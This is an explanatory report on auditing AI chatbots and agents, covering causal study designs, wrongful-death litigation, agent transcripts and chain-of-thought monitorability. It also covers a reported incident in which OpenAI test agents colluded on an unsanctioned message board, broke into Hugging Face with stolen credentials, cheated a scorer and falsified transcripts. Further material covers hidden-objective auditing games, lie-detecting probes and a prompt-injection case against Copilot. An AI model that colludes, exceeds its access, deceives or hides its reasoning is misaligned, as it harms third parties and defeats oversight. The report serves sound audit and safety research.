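Removing the prompt prevents 15 of the 20 bad replies, and so does removing the memory. These 15 occur only when both are present, perhaps because the prompt tells the chatbot to praise the user and the memory supplies a secret. Adding the two results would count the same replies twice. The company could prevent them by changing either part. The other five occur whatever the set-up, which suggests that the model or the user's own messages cause them. The regulator could test the user's messages by removing any instruction in them to play a character.

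An auditor who has only the records can compare conversations that happened to have different prompts or memories, but users who switch memory on may differ from those who don't.

In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to separate the layers of commercial chatbots, such as the model and its added safeguards, without internal access. They ran 420 multi-turn conversations, in English and French, designed to elicit harmful content from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The conversations covered six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill, and about a third (145) succeeded. For every chatbot except Meta AI, they tested both the consumer app and the developer interface, which lets other companies' software use the model with fewer added safeguards.

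| | Developer interface | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

Claude produced the content in 2% of 60 runs on the developer interface. If the others also had about 60 runs each, chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini's two figures but not the one between ChatGPT's.

The lower rate in OpenAI's app could come from the app's safeguards, a different model, or both. Steel and colleagues found that the app mostly used a smaller model than the one they had tested through the developer interface, and sometimes a more powerful one. They say they can't separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. An auditor with the provider's logs might know which model wrote each reply, but would not have the same attack run on both systems.

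The Meta AI result is easier to attribute because a filter blocked requests before the model could answer. These percentages all come from conversations with an automated attacker, so they don't measure effects on people. A high rate shows that a determined user can get harmful content, but it doesn't show that a distressed teenager will receive it without asking. Some of the detailed results also rest on very few runs. Gemini's app produced usable self-harm content in two of six attempts, which is compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 78%.

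Here is what each design can establish and what access it needs:

| Design | What it can establish | Black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort with adjustment | Effect on people, if the auditor has measured every important confounder | No, but it needs outcome data |
| Sudden model change | Effect of the change on people, if nothing else changed with it | No, but it needs outcome data |
| Provider's randomised test of versions | Effect of a version on people | No, but it needs the assignments and outcome data |
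| Randomised trial | Effect of the assigned features on participants | Yes, or the provider's cooperation |
| Simulated users | How the chatbot treats a given kind of user | Yes |
| Rewritten replies | Effect of one reply on the rest of a simulated conversation | Yes |
| Removing or comparing components | Which part produced the reply | Yes, with control over the parts |

### Causation in court

Statistical studies estimate whether a kind of reply raises the rate of harm among many users, while a court decides whether a defendant's conduct harmed one person. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which is a lower standard than the 95% confidence researchers usually want.

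California juries generally ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially, even if it wasn't the only cause. Under what lawyers call the but-for test, conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. The federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, claims that neither death would have occurred but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge noted that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's. The same chats may therefore satisfy the test for only one of the deaths.

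Population studies can help with an individual case. If a relative risk is free of confounding and the replies never prevent harm, the probability that they caused a given exposed person's harm is

$$P = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

The cohort's raw relative risk of 2.5 gives a $P$ of 60%, so it is more likely than not that the system caused the harm. After adjustment for severity, the relative risk is 1 and $P$ is zero. Some American courts have asked plaintiffs who rely on population studies to show that the risk at least doubled, because $P$ passes one half when the relative risk passes 2.

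That rule can leave real harm without a remedy. If encouraging replies raised the rate of hospital stays from 4% to 6%, they would have caused 10 of every 30 stays among people who received them. Each of those 30 people would have only a one in three chance of having been harmed by the chatbot, so none could win on the statistics alone. But a family with a detailed log and witnesses might prove its case without any population study.

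A court also has to decide what to compare the chatbot's conduct with. In a product liability case, the alternative is often a safer design rather than no product at all. The comparison can also separate a product's features from its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 order in which a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user regardless of what was posted there. That distinction matters for social networks because federal law generally protects them from liability for their users' posts. It is harder to apply to a chatbot because the product itself generates the harmful words.

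### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

The complaint relies heavily on counts from Adam's chats. According to his parents, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and the weekly number of flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

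These numbers are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known than of what ChatGPT caused. A reply that tells someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 mentions may include many of the more than 100 referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence. Chatbots also tend to write longer messages than their users, which could raise the count. Flags would have risen if ChatGPT was making Adam worse, but also if he was getting worse for other reasons and telling ChatGPT about it.

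Single exchanges may matter more to the but-for test than any of the totals. The complaint alleges that Adam wrote that he wanted his family to discover his plan and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If the full log confirms this, a jury could ask whether his parents would have intervened had ChatGPT answered differently.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law reports that the company points to his own statements that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. This is the argument from severity in the invented cohort. But earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out causation, because a reply may have the most effect on people already at risk. The law also generally holds defendants responsible for harming someone who was unusually vulnerable.

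OpenAI's other argument, that Adam misused ChatGPT, has no statistical equivalent. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, quotes OpenAI's answer as blaming the harm "in whole or in part" on his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". A user's misuse can reduce or defeat a company's liability even if the product contributed to the harm. Whether the use was unforeseeable can be judged partly from the records, and 377 flags would make it hard to argue that it was. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions that include some cases where the defendant could have foreseen it.

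Adam's parents say in their complaint that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and could have done the same in conversations about self-harm. A block would have prevented the later replies, but nobody can observe what Adam would have done next. Morrin and colleagues caution that an abrupt refusal may be harmful, since imposed endings in psychotherapy are associated with worse outcomes. They add that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. The family's case is stronger if the proposed alternative is a chatbot that kept talking and consistently urged him to tell his parents.

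The case has not reached a jury. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed basic questions that remained unsettled, including whether a chatbot is a product. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an earlier case over a death linked to Character.AI settled before the court reached the merits, so it offers no guidance on causation.

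Coordinating the cases lets the families share documents and argue common questions once, such as whether GPT-4o's design was defective. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original motion concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. A finding that the design was dangerous would help all five families, but each would still have to show that it contributed to their own relative's death.

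## Investigating an AI agent from its transcripts

An auditor needs an AI agent's transcript to find out what the agent did. A companion chatbot does harm through what it writes, but an agent can also delete a database, pay the wrong person or break into another company's servers, and the message it sends afterwards may not mention any of this.

### What a transcript contains

Suppose an airline owes a passenger a £200 refund. Its AI customer service agent looks up the booking, pays £420 and tells the passenger that the refund is on its way. A chat log would contain only the request and a polite, satisfactory reply, but the transcript would also contain the payment.

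*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete log into inputs, execution and outputs. Some inputs come from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its tools and prompts. During execution, the model writes text and calls a tool, the scaffold returns the result or an error message, and this repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The outputs are the agent's final answer and, in a test, the grade.

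| Part of the log | In the refund case | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The refund policy, the system prompt and the list of tools | Whether the agent broke a rule |
| Execution | The booking lookup, the database's answer, the model's reasoning and the payment | Whether the agent misread the fare or the database supplied the wrong one |
| Final output | The message to the passenger | Whether the agent reported the payment honestly |
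| Grading, if this was a test | The correct answer, the marking rule and the decision | Whether the agent or the test was at fault |

Kirgis and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, standard tests that usually report only whether an agent passed or failed. These results can overstate or understate an agent's ability. An agent can pass a programming test by copying the fix from the project's history, or fail because the scaffold lacks a tool the agent needs.

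The main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so models had completed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. The search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, but they checked each task by hand and found specific faults in the ones they removed. In nine tasks the answer marked correct contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

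The logs also showed a difference between GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash that would matter to an airline choosing between them. The two models scored about the same, but customers who pushed for an exception were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy.

The claim being made determines how carefully an auditor has to classify the logs. A few confirmed cases are enough to establish that an agent sometimes deletes databases, so the auditor should tolerate false alarms and focus on not missing any cases. For a claim that a certain behaviour makes failure more likely, both false alarms and misses can bias the result. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

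### What investigators need besides the transcript

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods used to investigate accidents in fields such as aviation. They look for causes in the system (its training, system prompt or scaffold), in the context (the task, the tools or a hostile web page) and in what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input. They use "cognitive" only for flaws in observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

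To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. If the airline's database returned a fare of £420, the main problem was in the context. If it returned £200 and the agent added the taxes twice, the agent made the error. If the airline had changed the agent's scaffold the day before, the change log would be the place to start.

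An investigation can stall without detailed logs and the model's reasoning. In 2025, researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public accounts don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. The logs and reasoning could help investigators tell which happened and judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

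Some evidence is missing from the transcript. An agent's log of a browser session may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session, or what was already in the shopping basket. Rerunning the incident also requires the exact model version, the scaffold's code and the settings that control randomness.

Providers may have deleted the logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which the provider stored nothing. If the airline discovered its overpayments when it closed its quarterly accounts, most of the provider's copies could be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent handles money or can access users' accounts.

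### Chain of thought as evidence

Many agents write a chain of thought before they act, and auditors can read it if the provider lets them. It seems to give the agent's reason for an action, which auditors would otherwise need the model's internals to find, but the stated reason may not be the real one. This is so even when the transcript shows that the agent did take the action, such as making a payment.

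*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show its actual reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may encode information in its choice of words that a reader wouldn't notice.

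Researchers can test for each problem. They add a hint to a question and check whether the hint appears in the reasoning, alter part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops. All of these tests require running the model again, so an auditor who has only transcripts has to rely on published results. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these results.

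The developers' reports suggest that auditors should be more cautious with the newest models. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Compared with earlier OpenAI models, Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning and has much more control over what its chain of thought contains. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more of this control than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Davies and Bearman add that a model able to disguise its reasoning will not necessarily do so.

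A chain of thought can be useful to an auditor even if it isn't a faithful account of the model's computation. *Lie to Me* (2026) and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) both distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a behaviour from the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* notes that reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. *Lie to Me* warns that reasoning can also seem faithful but be hard to monitor because it omits important factors.

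An incriminating chain of thought is much stronger evidence than an innocent-looking one. Suppose the airline agent writes that it will double the refund to calm an angry passenger, and then does so. The text is good evidence that the overpayment was deliberate, even if the passenger's anger wasn't the real reason for it. But if the reasoning mentions only the fare, the auditor can't conclude that the agent never considered the passenger's anger, because, as *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes, models can leave the true causes of their decisions out of the text.

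### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

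Outsiders then got an unusual chance to read the records. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR published their findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation comes close to a records-only audit because they couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI calls HPIM. Goyal, Cen and Ho cite this restriction in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) as an example of how little authority outside auditors have. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

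The investigators had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says OpenAI dictated the terms. METR says that the two organizations agreed on them, that six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed, and that OpenAI requested the seventh, about the test. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach.

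OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the published report, apart from its general scope and terms. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It took no payment from OpenAI. However, METR admits it worried that a report of this kind could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but a regulator with the power to demand records would have less reason to worry about losing access.

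### Getting a complete set of transcripts

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these they could learn how agents carried out the attack, but not how many agents had used the message board without joining in. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had interacted with the board and found 1,196 transcripts. Together with the first batch, this gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, all with raw chains of thought. They also had a copy of the board containing more than 70,000 messages and files.

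To find out what was missing from their set of transcripts, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because most of the transcripts had small gaps, the set captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

An earlier message board had already disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the affected software while fixing a security problem, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps. If OpenAI had copied the board before replacing the software, the investigators could have checked this themselves.

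OpenAI copied the main board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages but can't rule it out. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small tests. The software that records an agent's actions should therefore write to a place the agent can't reach, and promptly send copies to someone outside the team running the agent.

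### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few auditors could afford such an analysis without help from the company under investigation.

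The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked what they could but often had to accept the agents' conclusions, and they expect other errors remain.

If analysis agents are biased towards the agents they investigate, that may be worse than random mistakes. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent-sounding description. The summary by one analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk of METR told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very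 credulous".

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR didn't catch it lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. Where confidentiality allows, an auditor should use a model from a different developer. It might also help to have one annotator read only the actions, because the reasoning seems to have swayed METR's analysis agents. A person could then review every case where this annotator disagrees with one that read the full transcript.

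### How well the records support the findings

The investigation's account of what happened and on what scale is well supported. The main board began on the evening of 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face escalated on 11 July, and activity fell sharply on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended. The messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, and the transcripts are consistent with Hugging Face's statement that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Times within a transcript are less certain because the investigators had to reconstruct them, though they checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

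Claims about frequency again depend on the denominator. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The higher figure is better evidence of what an agent does once other agents invite it to join. Neither figure predicts how the same models would behave in ordinary use, where most tasks can be completed and there may be no other agents to talk to.

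The records also don't establish a difference between the models. HPIM accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, but OpenAI may simply have run far more HPIM agents on the test. To compare the two models, an auditor would need to know how many agents of each had the opportunity to join, and OpenAI redacted some of the launch figures.

An agent's transcript can record that it copied a file, but not how the loss of that file affected anyone, so the best evidence of the effect on Hugging Face is on the company's servers. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

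The investigators inferred the agents' motive mainly from their chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas early accounts held that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Their actions support METR's conclusion, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to attack another company for them.

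Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the same report, adds that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". These statements are somewhat credible because they are incriminating and because the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. But credulous analysis agents selected many of the extracts, and nobody could rerun HPIM to test whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

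The records provide even less evidence about why the models had these inclinations. METR thinks the test contributed, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and an agent with an impossible task has more reason to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving the same models only solvable tasks. An OpenAI researcher also mentioned that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. The investigation's scope did not include whether that training led them to take orders from strangers on a message board.

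### Root-cause investigations

METR had proposed a more thorough kind of investigation in July, before it began work at OpenAI. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review an investigation of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Its proposal asks for much more than the investigators received a few weeks later:

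| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
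| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

The searches of training data could have followed up a report from several OpenAI researchers, who told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An investigator with the training records could find the earliest examples and check whether agents that used such boards earned higher rewards. If they did, training may have reinforced the habit. But the agents that used the boards might instead have been more persistent, and would have scored well anyway.

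Retraining the model without the suspect episodes would be a better test. If the new version stopped looking for other agents to cheat with, the investigator would have good evidence that those episodes caused the behavior. But retraining a large model is expensive, and a smaller substitute might not behave the same way. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

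Companies have reasons to resist such requests. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, and a model that has attacked another company is dangerous to run. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access on the developer's premises. A company can then restrict access to a dangerous model instead of destroying it, and keep the matching scaffold and settings, so that investigators can later run it in isolation.

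## Deciding whether model internals are needed

METR asked for access to models and training data because it could not tell from transcripts alone why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did. The regulator in the invented case might want the companion chatbot's internals for the same reason. The provider will probably resist, since leaked weights would give competitors its product. Before asking for the internals, the regulator should work out which of the five claims they would help it establish.

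### How a probe reads activations

A language model breaks text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In two of the models discussed below, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, the list has 8,192 numbers at every layer. Nobody can tell what the numbers mean by looking at them, but some patterns in them correlate with properties an auditor cares about, such as whether the model is writing something false.

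A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise such a pattern. To build one that detects lies, an auditor collects replies already labelled as lies or as honest, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer. Averaging over the tokens of a reply gives a single list, $\bar{h}$. The simplest kind of probe then calculates

$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)}}$$

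Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the lies score high and the honest replies score low. The auditor then tests the probe on replies not used in training. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every lie scores higher than every honest reply.

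A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. An auditor might be able to use a probe to predict a user's age from the activations even if age has no influence on the reply. To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor can try steering, which means changing the activations while the model is writing and seeing whether the reply changes.

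Probes and steering belong to interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour. Other interpretability tools are more exploratory. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers label each feature from the text that activates it. The logit lens translates a middle layer's activations directly into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

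Auditors can use these tools on old conversations if somebody has kept the weights. For their experiment on lies, Goyal and colleagues replayed finished transcripts through the models that had produced them and saved the activations. Replaying about 20,000 short transcripts took 2.4 hours on specialised chips, so computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But a replay reproduces the original activations only if the auditor has everything the model received, including the system prompt and any stored memory, so auditors with white-box access still need complete records.

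### The case against black-box audits in 2024

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside auditors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, been able to do little more than query them. The researchers feared that such limited access would become the norm.

Critics have made several objections to auditing a model without access to its internals. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they may never find the one that triggers a failure. A company that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Auditors can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. They also can't rely on the model's explanations of its own answers.

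Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have white-box access and what they called outside-the-box access, meaning training data, documentation and the company's internal test results. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of searching by trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples to see whether abilities that safety training suppressed come back.

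They illustrate the value of interpretability with the example of sycophancy. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can find examples but can't show that there are none. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers this way.

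The logic is sound, but the test may rarely give that result. If a fifteen-year-old tells the companion chatbot about a maths exam and a curfew, a capable model's activations will very likely contain something about the user's age. A probe would find it, but the regulator would still not know whether that information affected the replies. If the probe found nothing, the provider would have to show that a better probe would also have found nothing.

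Later evidence better supports the argument that access to model internals makes searching more efficient. Angell and colleagues' later method for estimating the chance of rare harmful replies needed far fewer samples than plain repeated sampling, and it requires access to the model's weights.

To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box methods through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or in a secure room at the company. Auditors would also have confidentiality duties like those in finance. METR's visits to OpenAI suggest that working on site is practical, at least for reading transcripts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that access is necessary for a rigorous audit but doesn't guarantee one.

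### How much access, data and computing power help

Two years later, Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model, compared with having more data or computing power. The auditor was a small neural network, which they call a probe even though it saw only the model's outputs at the lowest level of access. They varied the number of model layers the probe could see, the number of queries or transcripts it had, and its size, and ran each combination 64 times.

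**Differences between groups.** The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, and $A$ marks the group. The models were 1,650 small classifiers that gave yes-or-no answers to inputs of five numbers, and the probe saw between 4 and 100 queries with their answers. Extra queries cut the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if it was large enough to use them, while access to internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

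This is encouraging for an auditor who has only interaction records. The experiment drew its queries at random from a fixed pool, so the probe's success didn't depend on carefully chosen questions, and a large log could serve much the same purpose as those queries. But every query in the experiment had a correct group label, whereas the regulator may not know which users are under 18. Teenagers also write to the chatbot about different things than adults do.

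In the second task, a dishonest developer received one input but reported the model's answer to another. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 1,500 small classifiers. To make the swap hard to notice, they chose a similar input on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite answer. When the probe saw only the answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no alone doesn't show which input produced it.

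Access to the raw score behind each answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, although audits with more queries did better than those with very few.

A provider could cheat in a similar way by replacing its worst replies before handing over a log. The regulator would have a somewhat better chance than the probe, because a chatbot's reply usually contains many clues about the message it answers. The regulator could also compare the log with users' own copies, which requires no access to the model. Internals would help only if they were genuine, and a provider willing to fake replies might fake activations too, although faking them convincingly would take more work.

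**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and a hidden system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Goyal and colleagues counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Adding one layer therefore slightly more than made up for having one-thirtieth of the data. Nearly all of the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average.

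The 0.90 seems to depend partly on output probabilities, which a chat log doesn't contain. With reply text alone, the results ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. But the probe received the text as little more than compressed counts of the words in it. An LLM annotator could probably have caught most of these lies by checking whether the statements were true. The comparison shows how much internals add to a very crude analysis of transcripts, and they would add less to a good one.

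A larger problem was that the trained probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on new kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, it changed its usual answer when the user mentioned a harmful purpose. In the last, it described its own character as the opposite of what it had said before. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. For changed answers to dangerous questions, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than chance.

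More data and more access sometimes made this worse. The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. Llama's probe lost the least performance on the false self-descriptions, which could also come after an instruction to lie.

An auditor of a real chatbot would struggle to avoid this problem. Training a probe requires examples already labelled as lies, and the easiest way to get them is to tell the model to lie. A probe trained this way would have excellent test scores but might miss the lies users actually received. Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers who already know the right answers, and they warn that their results may not hold for other tasks. Two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers, and the third used benchmark questions instead of real conversations.

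Like the LLM annotator, a probe could also produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor who trains a lie detector knows what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to study the harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know what the problem is. In these games, one group trains a model to have a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

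In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held such a game with a model trained to earn high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team restricted to queries failed.

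The game supports Casper and colleagues' case for more access, but it doesn't show that interpretability was responsible for the result. An auditor who has both the weights and the training data may find the answer in the data. Only one team had to rely on queries, so its failure might be due as much to the team as to its limited access. The same people can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

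Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two methods of teaching the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it. The behaviours included steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached, flattering users, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

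The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues ordinary text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
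| Prefilling: the investigator supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of tests by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The figures for text completion, user sampling and prefilling are for versions in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

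The white-box tools gave mixed results. Among models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. Among models with the stronger training against confession, it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points.

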